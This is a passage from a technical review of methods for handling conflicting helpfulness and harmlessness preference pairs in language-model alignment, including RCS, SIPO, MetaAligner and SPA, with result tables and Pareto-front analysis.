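| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 15 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 1.9 |
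| 8 | 45 | 22.5 | 11.3 | 5.6 |
| 12 | 91 | 45.5 | 22.8 | 11.4 |
| 16 | 153 | 76.5 | 38.3 | 19.1 |

A prompt fails only if it has no consistent comparison. With two new responses, 4% of prompts fail for two independent objectives, 26% for three and 52% for four. With eight new responses, almost no prompts fail for two objectives, and about 0.15% fail for three.

Xu and colleagues found that the failure rate on UltraFeedback falls as *n* rises over these same values, with conciseness as the fourth objective. *Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the same paper, reports no failures with two objectives and 30 with three at *n* = 8. If those 30 are out of the 10,000 prompts used in training, the rate is 0.3%, about twice what independent objectives would give. Sampling can therefore replace nearly every discarded pair when there are only a few objectives.

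Sampling becomes less practical as objectives are added. Each new independent objective halves the share of consistent comparisons, while the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses, so a developer needs about 41% more responses per added objective to get the same number of consistent pairs. With 15 independent objectives, a developer would need 182 responses to get an average of one consistent pair per prompt. Tong and colleagues, whose filter left so few pairs, had 16. If the gaps on any two objectives had a correlation of 0.5, five responses would be enough. Whether RCS is feasible with many objectives therefore depends far more on how the objectives correlate than on how many responses a developer can sample.

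### What it costs

For 10,000 prompts and two objectives, sampling took 15 minutes and training took 40 minutes on eight Nvidia H800 GPUs. Together they took 1.38 times as long as training alone. Xu and colleagues don't list a separate time for scoring, which grows with the number of objectives and the number of responses. They estimate that mixing the old harmlessness pairs into the new data adds more time, because it doubles the training time. Fifteen independent objectives would need 180 new responses per prompt, which would take over five and a half hours to generate at the same sampling speed.

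A developer can sample responses once and use the resulting pairs to train several models. Xu and colleagues trained the open model Mistral-7B on RCS pairs that they had built with Llama-3. After harmlessness training, Mistral-7B had a harmless rate of 85.76% and a helpful win rate of 42.11%. Helpfulness training on the original UltraFeedback pairs then changed these to 50.96% and 74.16%, while using the RCS pairs instead changed them to 70.19% and 80.38%. The RCS pairs gave better results on both measures, but the harmless rate still fell by more than 15 percentage points.

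Reinforcement learning often needs no extra sampling, because it already generates a group of responses for every prompt. In *GPDPO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues add a DPO-style loss to the usual objective, computed on dominance pairs that include a response removed by the older conflict filter. The loss has a weight of 0.1. It changes only the probabilities of the removed responses and uses the others as fixed points of comparison.

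The older filter relies on the group's average, so its decision about a response can change when the group does. In their experiments, enlarging the group from 4 responses to 64 reversed 16% of the filter's decisions with two rewards and 27% with three. Comparing pairs avoids this problem because whether one response dominates another depends only on those two responses. Further sampling can therefore add consistent pairs but never invalidate one.

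### Results of training one objective after another

In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues took the Llama-3 model they had already trained for harmlessness and trained it for helpfulness on different data. One comparison method, RSDPO-W, also uses sampled responses, but it pairs those with the highest and lowest average rewards, whether or not they conflict.

| Data for the helpfulness step | UltraFeedback: harmless (%) | UltraFeedback: helpful (%) | HelpSteer2: harmless (%) | HelpSteer2: helpful (%) |
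|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 90.38 | 35.90 | 90.38 | 35.90 |
| Original pairs | 56.53 | 72.29 | 71.24 | 60.24 |
| Original pairs plus harmlessness pairs | 76.53 | 63.72 | 83.26 | 52.09 |
| RSDPO-W | 74.57 | 66.88 | 80.76 | 55.40 |
| RCS | 84.42 | 71.13 | 84.15 | 62.85 |

On UltraFeedback, RCS achieved 97% of the helpfulness gain from the original pairs, and harmlessness fell by 6 points instead of 34. Filtering without sampling kept harmlessness at 90.96% but achieved only a fifth of the helpfulness gain. Neither model dominates the other, but most developers would probably prefer the RCS model. RCS also beat mixing and RSDPO-W on both measures and both datasets, although it led mixing by less than a point in harmlessness on HelpSteer2.

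The results were similar with SPO, which adds a margin term to the loss, and RCS reached 88.07% and 69.19% on UltraFeedback. The results with MODPO were less favourable. In the first version of the paper, Xu and colleagues report that training on RCS data from UltraFeedback again made the model more helpful than training on mixed data (81.42% against 75.03%), but gave a lower harmless rate (65.00% against 69.42%). MODPO gave helpfulness 90% of the weight in these runs, which may explain why harmlessness was low with every dataset.

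RCS made the order of training matter less. With the original pairs, each objective scored higher when it was trained last. Training for helpfulness last gave 56.53% on harmlessness and 72.29% on helpfulness, while training for harmlessness last gave 75.07% and 62.36%. With RCS, training for helpfulness last gave 84.42% and 71.13%, and training for harmlessness last gave 85.38% and 72.43%.

Adding truthfulness as a third step shows that RCS preserves what a model has learned better than it reverses earlier losses. When the starting model had learned helpfulness from the original UltraFeedback pairs, a truthfulness step with RCS raised its harmless rate only from 56.53% to 62.11%. When the helpfulness step had also used RCS data, the final model had a harmless rate of 86.34%, a helpful win rate of 75.52% and a truthfulness score of 67.04%. The two models' harmless rates were 28 points apart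 before the truthfulness step and 24 points apart after it.

The main comparison is harder to interpret because the runs used different learning rates, which set the size of each update. Xu and colleagues used 0.0001 for the original pairs, but for RCS pairs they used 0.00002 on UltraFeedback and 0.00001 on HelpSteer2. Updates five to ten times smaller should keep a model closer to its harmless starting point, whatever the data. They may account for some of the preserved harmlessness, but they can't easily explain why helpfulness rose as much as it did.

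### What the consistency rule adds

The ablation on HelpSteer2 separates the effect of sampling from the effect of the consistency rule:

| Training pairs | Harmless rate (%) | Helpful win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 71.24 | 60.24 |
| Sampled, widest helpfulness gap, conflicts allowed | 70.00 | 69.56 |
| Sampled, random consistent pair | 86.73 | 55.04 |
| Sampled, consistent pair with the widest helpfulness gap (RCS) | 84.15 | 62.85 |

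Sampling without the consistency rule raised helpfulness by 9 points and left harmlessness about the same. Adding the rule then raised harmlessness by 14 points and lowered helpfulness by 7, so the rule still trades some helpfulness for harmlessness. RCS, which combines the two steps, beats the original pairs on both measures because sampling added more helpfulness than the rule removed.

How firm is the gain in helpfulness over the original pairs? AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the 2.6-point advantage of RCS could easily be chance. The 14-point gain in harmlessness from the consistency rule could not, since it amounts to 74 of the 520 AdvBench prompts. It is also the best evidence for the rule, provided that all the sampled datasets used the same learning rate. (Xu and colleagues list rates only for the original pairs and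 RCS.)

### How good are the sampled pairs?

RCS relies on reward models for every decision. The four scorers that led to similar models included implicit rewards from DPO-trained models and versions of ArmoRM, an open reward model that scores several objectives. Some were trained on the dataset in use and others on a different one. Comparing them can't reveal a bias they all share, such as higher scores for long answers or ethical reminders.

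Choosing the pair with the widest measured helpfulness gap also favours pairs whose gap is inflated by scoring errors. Suppose the true helpfulness of the responses has a standard deviation of 1, and so does the scorer's error. Ignoring the consistency rule, the widest measured gap among ten responses then averages about 4.4, but the true gap between the same two responses averages only 2.2. That is still a clear difference in helpfulness, but in sequential training the harmlessness gap can be tiny, because RCS only requires it to be positive. When it is tiny, the scorer may well have the order wrong.

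#### More samples can make the rejected response too bad

With very large samples, the pair with the widest score gap may be a poor choice even if the scores are correct. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a single reward and paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one. As they increased the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200, the trained models didn't steadily improve, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse.

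They then picked seven points in each prompt's reward distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings and found that the rejected response should come from two standard deviations below the mean rather than the minimum. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing that response with one two standard deviations above the mean gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, about 3 percentage points higher than pairing the maximum with the minimum. Pairs with a small reward gap did much worse. Pairing the maximum with the minimum gave the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues read as a sign of overfitting.

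The finding is no reason to worry about RCS at its usual number of samples. The worst of ten responses is on average only 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 2.7 for the worst of 200. But a developer who samples hundreds of responses to satisfy many objectives would reach the range where Xiao and colleagues found problems. They propose using the worst of five random samples as the rejected response and the best of all samples as the chosen one. With RCS, that pair would also have to pass the consistency test.

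#### Both responses can be poor

A consistent pair with a wide gap may still have a mediocre chosen response. Suppose one consistent pair has helpfulness scores of 0.5 and 0.0, and another has 0.9 and 0.5. When selecting for helpfulness, RCS selects the first pair because its gap is wider, although the second contains a much better response.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give a reason to prefer the second. When they kept the chosen responses fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, the trained models changed little. When they improved the chosen responses, the models improved, even with the gap between chosen and rejected held constant. Their theory explains why. If chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

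$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, π_l and π_ref cancel, leaving π_w. The trained model then writes like the chosen responses and is only as good as they are. A smaller β more strongly favours responses that are common among the chosen and rare among the rejected, but it still can't add answers that the sampling model never writes.

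The two safeguards, a minimum gap and a floor on the chosen response's score, made little difference to Xu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model. Replacing the small model's responses with those of a larger Llama-3 model raised the harmless rate from 80.76% to 90.38% and the helpful win rate from 61.98% to 65.09%. Better candidates helped more than stricter selection among weak ones, as Pan and colleagues would predict.

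#### A small loss of diversity

Xu and colleagues also checked whether the new data is less fluent or more uniform. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict, and Self-BLEU, which is higher when the responses share more wording.

| Measure | Original pairs | RCS | RSDPO-W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.932 | 0.949 | 0.955 |

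Both sampled datasets are slightly worse than the original on both measures. Since RSDPO-W has no consistency rule, the loss probably comes from taking most responses from one model. But these measures compare wording, so they could miss a change in content. For instance, if RCS rarely chose short refusals, Self-BLEU might not show it.

### Beating a sampled response doesn't settle the original conflict

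In the sibling example, RCS discards the comparison between A and C and trains on E over F instead. The new pair is consistent, but E's harmlessness score is 0.75, lower than A's or C's. Training on this pair teaches the model that E is better than F, a bad answer, but not whether A or C is better. E also doesn't combine the strengths of A and C.

This may also help explain why harmlessness fell by six points on UltraFeedback even though the chosen response in every RCS pair had the higher harmlessness score. The new responses came from the supervised fine-tuned model, whose harmless rate was 46.73%, while the model in training had already reached 90.38%, so a chosen response could be safer than the rejected one but less safe than what the model in training would have written.

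A response that dominates both originals is much harder to find than a consistent pair. Suppose again that two objectives are independent, and that new responses are as good on average as the originals. A new response then has a 1 in 3 chance of being the most helpful of the three and a 1 in 3 chance of being the most harmless, so it has a 1 in 9 chance of beating both originals on both objectives. With eight new responses, about 46% of conflicting pairs get at least one that dominates both originals, while practically every prompt has some consistent pair. The share would be lower if the originals came from a stronger model than the one being sampled, as some in UltraFeedback do. Even when a dominating response exists, RCS won't necessarily choose it, because it selects by the widest gap between any two responses and doesn't compare the chosen one with both originals.

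## Can a model write a response that beats both sides of a conflict?

Ordinary sampling often fails to produce an answer that is better than both responses in a conflicting pair. Several teams have therefore tried having a model rewrite a draft to improve it on named objectives, or write a response aimed at high scores. Li and colleagues' SIPO combines rewriting with a dominance test. Two methods from 2024 came before it.

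### Two forerunners

*MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate model to rewrite other models' answers. Each training example contains a question, an answer, an instruction to improve the answer on certain objectives, and the better answer the model should produce. A conflicting pair supplies two examples. For the sibling answers A and C, the instruction in one example is to make C more helpful, with A as the target, and the instruction in the other is to make A more harmless, with C as the target. The examples don't contradict each other, because each instruction names only the objectives on which the target is better.

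MetaAligner therefore uses every conflicting pair, but with two objectives, neither response in a conflicting pair is better on both. Only strictly dominant pairs contain such a response, so when a user asks for both improvements at once, the model has to rely on what it learned from the dominant pairs or combine two improvements it learned separately.

On average, a 7-billion-parameter rewriter improved LLaMA2-Chat-70B's answers on several objectives at once. When GPT-4 compared answers on Anthropic-HH with the dataset's reference answers, rewriting raised the win rate by 17 percentage points for harmlessness, 14 for helpfulness and 29 for humour. The rewriter also did better than LLaMA2-Chat-70B rewriting its own answers on six of seven objectives across two datasets. The exception was helpfulness on UltraFeedback, where the rewriter's win rate was 54.7% and LLaMA2-Chat-70B's was 57.6%.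 A rewriter much weaker than the original model can make answers worse. The smallest one, with 1.1 billion parameters, lowered the harmlessness win rate of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet by 4 points while raising its helpfulness win rate by 2. These figures are all averages, so they don't show how often a rewrite beat its own draft on every objective.

In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) scored existing responses with reward models, added the scores to the prompts, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to write the matching responses. A user can then request high scores in the prompt. Few responses in the data scored high on both objectives, so the team had the model write 20,000 more. For each one, they requested the maximum score on every objective except one, which they gave a random target.

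Their filter drops a response only if it falls at or below the 70th percentile on every objective. It keeps a response at the 95th percentile for helpfulness and the 5th for harmlessness, but drops one at the 65th for both. With two independent objectives, it keeps 51% of responses. The filter collects responses near the Pareto front, including the extremes, but never checks whether a new response dominates an old one. The new data improved the front, and each round took about 50 GPU hours.

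*ParetoHqD* (2025) develops the same idea in two stages. It first fine-tunes models on small sets of high-quality responses, with each set selected for one preference direction. Those models then generate the data for the second stage.

### How SIPO works

SIPO has a stricter target: the new response must beat both originals on every objective. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the procedure has five steps:

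1. Train one DPO model on the helpfulness labels and another on the harmlessness labels, including those of conflicting pairs.
2. For each conflicting pair, generate new answers to its prompt by mixing the two models' predictions with MOD, at several preference weights.
3. Have a model review each answer and suggest improvements. The mix that wrote the answer then rewrites it.
4. Score the answers with implicit rewards, and keep those that score higher than both originals under every model. If several pass, pick the one with the highest average score.
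5. Train both DPO models further on two new pairs per prompt. The new answer is the chosen response in both, and each original is the rejected response in one.

The first step can use conflicting labels because each model trains on only one objective's labels. Varying the weight in the second step produces answers that range from the most forthcoming to the most cautious.

For the review, Li and colleagues ask for three concise suggestions and include worked examples in the prompt. They designed the reviewer as another mix of the models, but found that the models wrote similar reviews, so they used only the harmlessness model on BeaverTails and only the correctness model on HelpSteer, where the two objectives are correctness and verbosity.

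The filter uses six models: the two DPO models and four soups of them, with weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The soups may add little to the two DPO models. If averaging the parameters roughly averages the log-probabilities, an answer that leads by 3 under one DPO model and by 1 under the other will lead by between 1 and 3 under every soup. The candidates include both the rewritten answers and the originals, so if the team also sampled at six weights, each prompt had up to 12 candidates.

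In the last step, the loss for a new response *y_c* and an original *y_l* is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_c)-\hat r(y_l)\big)-\frac{\alpha}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$$

Here |*y_c*| is the length of the new response, α is 0.1, and the reference model inside *r̂* is the DPO model from step 1. The second term has the opposite sign in the paper, apparently by mistake, since that would make the new response less likely. Li and colleagues add the second term to prevent forgetting. It also counters DPO's tendency to make both responses less likely.

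### What the rewriting changes

An appendix to the paper works through a BeaverTails prompt about what the United States should do to prevent people on welfare from having kids. The sampled draft accepts the premise and recommends support for families, tax credits for people who delay having children until they are financially stable, and access to contraception and sex education.

The review suggests that the answer avoid proposing government restrictions on reproductive choices, address the root causes of poverty, and support giving people the resources to make informed decisions. The rewritten answer opens with a new statement that people should make their own reproductive choices "without interference from the government or any other authority". It then repeats the draft almost word for word, including the tax credits and the stated aim of preventing people on welfare from having kids.

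Li and colleagues fairly describe the rewrite as less harmful while preserving overall helpfulness. But SIPO needs an answer that is *more* helpful than both originals, and we can't tell from this case whether the rewrite is, because the draft isn't one of the originals. The review pushed the answer mainly towards safety, as you might expect from a reviewer trained for harmlessness.

The HelpSteer case has a different problem. The prompt contains a blog post about a Mexican children's magazine and a question about which sections the post mentions. The post names a section called "Preguntas y respuestas" (questions and answers) but doesn't describe it. The rewritten answer adds that readers submit questions and experts answer them. Li and colleagues present this rewrite as longer and still accurate. The added detail may well be true, but it has no basis in the post, so the rewriter increased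 verbosity with a claim that could have reduced correctness.

### Do the accepted responses dominate the originals?

SIPO found an acceptable response for 2,102 of 2,500 conflicting BeaverTails samples (84%) and for 369 of 582 from HelpSteer (63%). If the two objectives were independent and the new answers were no better than the originals, 12 candidates would include a dominating response for only about 54% of pairs. Either SIPO's models write better answers than the originals, or its filter passes answers it should reject.

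Li and colleagues checked the accepted responses with external reward models not used in the filtering. For each objective, they compared the average score of the new responses with that of the original responses that annotators preferred on that objective.

On HelpSteer, the new responses were better on both objectives. Correctness rose by 6%, and verbosity rose from 1.8 to 2.3. On BeaverTails, harmlessness rose from −11.5 to −0.4, but helpfulness fell by 0.4, from about 3.4 to 3.0. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, an annotator judging helpfulness would prefer the original response to the new one about 60% of the time.

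The BeaverTails result shows that some accepted responses don't dominate both originals, because average helpfulness could not have fallen if every accepted response had been more helpful than the more helpful original. The HelpSteer result is weaker evidence of success than it looks, because an average can rise even if many individual responses get worse. To measure dominance directly, you would have to compare each new response with its own two originals and count how many beat both on both objectives.

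#### How a noisy filter lets the average fall

It may seem odd that a filter for more helpful answers can select answers that are less helpful on average. This can happen when good answers are rare and the scores are noisy. Let *d* be the true helpfulness lead of a new answer over the more helpful original, and suppose it follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation *s*. The filter sees *d* plus an independent error with standard deviation *e*, and accepts the answer if the sum is positive. The average true lead of the accepted answers is then

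$$\mathbb{E}[d\mid\text{accepted}]=\mu+\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\cdot\frac{\phi(a)}{\Phi(a)},\qquad a=\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative distribution. If the typical new answer is one unit less helpful than the better original (μ = −1, *s* = 1), the results are:

| Standard deviation of the error | Share accepted | Average true lead of accepted answers |
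|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | +0.53 |
| 1 | 24% | −0.08 |
| 2 | 33% | −0.51 |

Noise makes the filter accept more answers and makes the accepted answers worse, so a high yield is not proof of quality. The numbers in the example are invented, but the situation resembles BeaverTails, where the more helpful original response is often helpful because it complies with a harmful request. The responses that annotators preferred for helpfulness had an average harmlessness score of −19.9, far below the −11.5 average for those they preferred for harmlessness. It will usually be hard to write a safer answer that matches them on helpfulness.

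Several studies suggest that implicit rewards may be noisy. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that they fitted the training data about as well as separately trained reward models did. On five kinds of data that differed from the training data, implicit rewards were less accurate by 3% on average and 7% at most. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) also found lower validation accuracy for implicit rewards in a summarisation task, across three model sizes and four random seeds. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examines the same gap. SIPO's filter faces this kind of shift, since its DPO models are trained on the original responses and then score newly written ones.

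#### The models favour their own writing

SIPO's scores also have a systematic bias. A response sampled from a DPO model π has, on average, a positive implicit reward under that same model, while one sampled from the reference model has a negative one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)]=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\ge 0,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r(y)]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\le 0$$

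Because the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is never negative, a DPO model will tend to score its own answers above samples from its reference model, whatever it has learned. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their main reference model on the original responses, so those responses should resemble its samples and tend to score lower too. If a model trained for helpfulness had only learned to write longer answers, it would still score its long answers as more helpful than the originals.

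Requiring a win under both DPO models limits this bias, because an answer typical of one model may be unlikely under the other. This requirement doesn't help when an answer is typical of both.

Another doubt is that the printed scoring formula, β log π(*y*|*x*), leaves out the reference model. Suppose training raised an original response's log-probability from −200 under the reference model to −190, and a new response's from −150 to −148. The implicit reward is higher for the original, whose log-probability rose by 10, compared with 2 for the new response. The printed formula scores the new response higher, because −148 is higher than −190. Since each additional token lowers the log-probability, the printed formula would generally favour short responses. The accepted HelpSteer responses were more verbose than the originals, which suggests that the code includes the reference model and that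 the printed formula omits it by mistake.

### Which parts of the method matter?

Li and colleagues tested each part by removing or replacing it and then comparing the Pareto fronts:

| Change to SIPO | BeaverTails | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|
| No refinement | Worse | Worse, by more than on BeaverTails |
| No filtering (a random sample of rewritten answers, equal in number) | Worse than without refinement | Worse than without refinement, and below MOD at some weights |
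| New response paired only with the preferred original | About the same | Worse |
| The same, plus the original pair | Worse | Worse |
| Original pair only | Worst of the pairings | Worst of the pairings, and below MOD |

The MOD baseline mixes the first-stage models without any further training, so a result below it means the extra training did harm. Removing the filter hurt performance more than removing the refinement did. The filter is evidently useful despite its errors, and rewriting alone doesn't reliably produce good training data.

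The last row shows that SIPO's gains don't come simply from longer training. Li and colleagues attribute the poor result in that row to conflicting preferences, but the conflict takes effect only when MOD combines the single-objective models. Overfitting could also explain the result, because the first stage had already trained on the same labels for three epochs.

Pairing the new response with both originals helped on HelpSteer. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained only against the preferred original can stop ranking the other one as worse. Adding a pair with the worse original lowers its probability directly, without using the disputed comparison between the two originals.

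The team also applied SIPO to pairs without conflict, where it brought no improvement and sometimes did worse than MOD. This supports their view that the benefit comes from resolving conflicts. If any self-written response that passed the filter made good training data, SIPO should have helped on these pairs too. A less favourable explanation is that more of the responses may have passed the filter by mistake, since one original in a pair without conflict is already better on both objectives and may be harder for the model to truly beat. An external check of these accepted responses could distinguish the two explanations.

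### When no such response exists

Some conflicts have no solution of the kind SIPO looks for. If one objective rewards length and another brevity, no answer can be both longer than the longer original and shorter than the shorter one. For helpfulness and harmlessness, whether a solution exists depends on the prompt. In the methamphetamine example, a new answer would have to be more helpful than full instructions and safer than a refusal.

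A refusal is hard to beat on harmlessness. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), a model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts and got the highest harmlessness score and the lowest helpfulness score of the models compared. If a scorer rates a plain refusal as perfectly safe, no response can score strictly higher on harmlessness, as with C in the sibling example.

But a response to a sensitive prompt can sometimes be both helpful and safe. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *SPA*, give the example of a user who asks what to do about thoughts of self-harm. A generic refusal may make the user feel dismissed. An answer that offers support and explains how to get help could be both more useful and safer. Conflicts like this are the best candidates for rewriting because they come from weaknesses in the two existing responses.

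SIPO's filter should distinguish prompts that have a solution from those that don't, because it should reject every candidate when none can dominate. But testing more candidates makes it more likely that one will pass by mistake. If each of 12 candidates has an independent 10% chance of passing wrongly, at least one will pass for about 72% of the prompts that have no solution. Real errors are probably correlated, which would lower that figure, but choosing the highest-scoring candidate still tends to select one whose score is too high.

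If the filter wrongly accepts a response, the data can look free of conflict but still contain a trade-off. Suppose it accepts a polite refusal with some safety advice as an answer to the methamphetamine prompt. SIPO then trains both models to prefer the refusal to the instructions. This reverses the original label for the helpfulness model, so harmlessness in effect takes priority even though nobody chose a weight. The drop in average helpfulness on BeaverTails suggests that this happens to some extent.

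Li and colleagues mention an alternative that doesn't need a dominating response. A model could write one answer that beats the more helpful original on helpfulness and another that beats the more harmless original on harmlessness. Each answer would then serve as the chosen response for its objective. They haven't tested this, and they expect it to be less effective at pushing the Pareto front outwards. It would apply to prompts where the objectives truly conflict, although a more helpful answer to a dangerous request might also be more dangerous.

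### More rounds and stricter acceptance

Since SIPO produces improved models, a developer can run it again, using those models to write and judge new responses. Li and colleagues tried a second round on BeaverTails. The new responses had an average helpfulness score of 6.3, up from about 3.0 in the first round. The original responses that annotators preferred on helpfulness averaged 3.4. The second-round model also performed better overall than the first-round model.

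This is the best evidence that a model can learn to write responses that beat both sides, at least on average. It also shows that the dataset didn't make the first round's fall in helpfulness unavoidable. Two rounds on one dataset can't show how long the improvement would continue, and each round could reinforce the models' own biases. The external reward models provide some protection against this because they aren't used to select the data.

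SPA, by Huang and colleagues, has a stricter acceptance rule than SIPO. A model writes several draft answers to a prompt and scores each one for harmlessness and helpfulness. Given all the drafts and their scores, it then writes a single improved answer. SPA uses the prompt only if the model scores this answer above every draft on both objectives. SIPO requires a new response to beat only two existing ones, but those come from the dataset, whereas SPA compares the improved answer with the model's own drafts.

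Because the same model writes and judges, Huang and colleagues add a check on the spread of the scores. They had found that scores from Mistral-7B agreed less with those from GPT-4o once they included samples on which the drafts' scores varied widely. Their measure of spread is the determinant of the covariance matrix,

$$\det\Sigma=\mathrm{Var}(a)\,\mathrm{Var}(b)-\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)^2$$

where *a* and *b* are the drafts' scores on the two objectives. SPA discards a prompt if this value is above a threshold or equal to zero, on the grounds that zero means the drafts are uninformative. But the determinant is also zero when the scores lie on a straight line. Three drafts with harmlessness and helpfulness scores of (9, 3), (8, 4) and (7, 5) show as clear a trade-off as one could find, and the rule would remove them.

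SPA doesn't rely on dominance alone to settle conflicts. When it builds training pairs, the response with the higher harmlessness score wins, and helpfulness only breaks ties. In the sibling example, C would therefore beat A, however little it helped the user. In Huang and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GPT-4o scored the answers before and after training:

| Test prompts | Harmlessness before | Harmlessness after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
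|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 9.62 | 9.90 | 5.23 | 7.14 |
| WildGuard | 8.22 | 8.85 | 6.09 | 6.22 |

Helpfulness and harmlessness both improved on both sets of prompts, even though harmlessness always took priority. The large helpfulness gain on PKU-SafeRLHF suggests that many of the model's earlier answers were well inside the Pareto front, where one objective can improve without hurting the other. On WildGuard, another set of safety prompts, helpfulness barely rose.

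A stronger model could also write the new responses. Li and colleagues leave this for future work, but the MetaAligner results suggest that it would help. On UltraFeedback, the 13-billion-parameter rewriter raised win rates by an average of 12.6 points more than the 7-billion-parameter one. Stronger models would produce dominating responses more often, so the filter would have fewer chances to err. They would not help on prompts where the pair already contains both the best possible refusal and the most complete answer.

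## How do the resulting models compare on Pareto fronts?

A method that resolves conflicts in preference data should produce better models across a range of preference weights. Researchers usually check this with Pareto fronts, where each point gives a model's average scores at one weight.

### Further out or wider?

Suppose two families of models each offer three weights, with these average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness:

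| Weight on helpfulness | Wide family | Narrow family |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 8) | (5, 7) |
| 0.5 | (5, 5) | (6, 6) |
| 1 | (8, 2) | (7, 5) |

The narrow family's front is shorter than the wide family's but lies further out in the middle, so the narrow family is better for someone who wants a balance. Someone who cares about only one objective would do better with the wide family, whose most helpful model scores 8, compared with 7 for the narrow family's.

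Hypervolume summarizes each front as a single number. Each point on a front dominates a rectangle that extends back to a fixed reference point, and the hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover (or the volume, with three objectives). With the reference point at (0, 0), the wide family covers 2×8 + 3×5 + 3×2 = 37, and the narrow family covers 5×7 + 1×6 + 1×5 = 46. With it at (−10, −10), the wide family covers 297 and the narrow one 286. The ranking flips although no model has changed, because extreme points add more area when the reference point is farther away.

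Choosing the reference point therefore takes some care. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, set it to the lowest score any compared method gets on each objective, minus a tenth of the range. With this rule, adding one bad method changes every other method's hypervolume and can change their ranking.

Hypervolume also doesn't measure whether users get the model they asked for. Swapping the narrow family's weight-0 and weight-1 models would leave its hypervolume at 46. Lee and colleagues therefore also report the inner product, which scores each model with the weights the user requested and averages the results. The swap would lower it from 6.7 to 5.3. In a test on summaries, a method called Panacea, which feeds the weights into a model's adapter layers, had the highest inner product of five methods but the lowest hypervolume.

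In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) compared their method, MO-ODPO, at 11 weights with soups of models that they had trained by online DPO on one objective each. MO-ODPO writes the weights into the prompt, has the model generate two responses, and uses the one with the higher weighted score as the chosen response in a DPO update. The soups had the wider front and the highest scores on each single objective. MO-ODPO's front was further out and offered better compromises, because each single-objective model did poorly on the objective it had never trained on.

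A front traced by varying the weights on each objective can also miss Pareto-optimal models. *ParetoHqD* points out that if a front curves inwards, a weighted sum selects only its endpoints. For example, if three models score (8, 2), (4, 4) and (2, 8) on two objectives, none dominates another. But with weights that sum to 1, the middle model always has a weighted score of 4, while the better of the other two always scores at least 5. Missing the middle model matters less if a developer can mix models, because sending half of all prompts to each of the other two gives an average of (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4).

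### SIPO's fronts

Li and colleagues compared SIPO with four other methods (MODPO, DPO soups, the weighted DPO loss and MOD) at six weights. The main model was Llama-2-7B, and external reward models scored its answers to 500 BeaverTails questions and 188 HelpSteer questions.

SIPO's front lay furthest out on both datasets. MOD came second, and MODPO generally beat DPO soups and the weighted loss. SIPO's lead over MOD was larger on BeaverTails than on HelpSteer, which fits the higher share of conflicts in BeaverTails. Li and colleagues repeated the BeaverTails test with Alpaca-7B. They had to leave out the rewriting step because of the model's 512-token input limit, but SIPO still beat every baseline.

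Part of SIPO's lead over MODPO, DPO soups and the weighted loss comes from decoding, because SIPO's two models generate answers with MOD, which alone was already better than those three methods. Comparing SIPO with MOD, or soups made from SIPO's models with ordinary DPO soups, isolates the effect of the new training data. SIPO did better in both comparisons on both datasets, so its gain doesn't depend on one way of combining models.

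The size of the gain is less clear. The paper's introduction gives average improvements on BeaverTails of 2.1 for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness, but doesn't say over which method. The results section says the improvement is mostly in helpfulness, although the introduction gives a larger figure for harmlessness.

The difference in scales may explain this. Harmlessness scores vary widely on BeaverTails. The original responses that annotators preferred for harmlessness averaged 8.4 points more than those they preferred for helpfulness, so a gain of 3.0 points is moderate by comparison. The two statements could also refer to different baselines. An appendix charts the average gains over MOD, and SIPO might have improved mainly in helpfulness over MOD but in both objectives over a weaker method.

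The front gained helpfulness even though the new responses were on average 0.4 points less helpful than the originals that annotators preferred for helpfulness. This is probably because both of SIPO's models train on the new responses. In a conflicting pair, the safer original is by definition the less helpful one, and the harmlessness model had been trained to prefer it. SIPO then trains that model towards a response that is probably more helpful than the safer original, even if it is less helpful than the other original. This should add helpfulness mostly at weights that favour harmlessness.

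### RCS at equal weights

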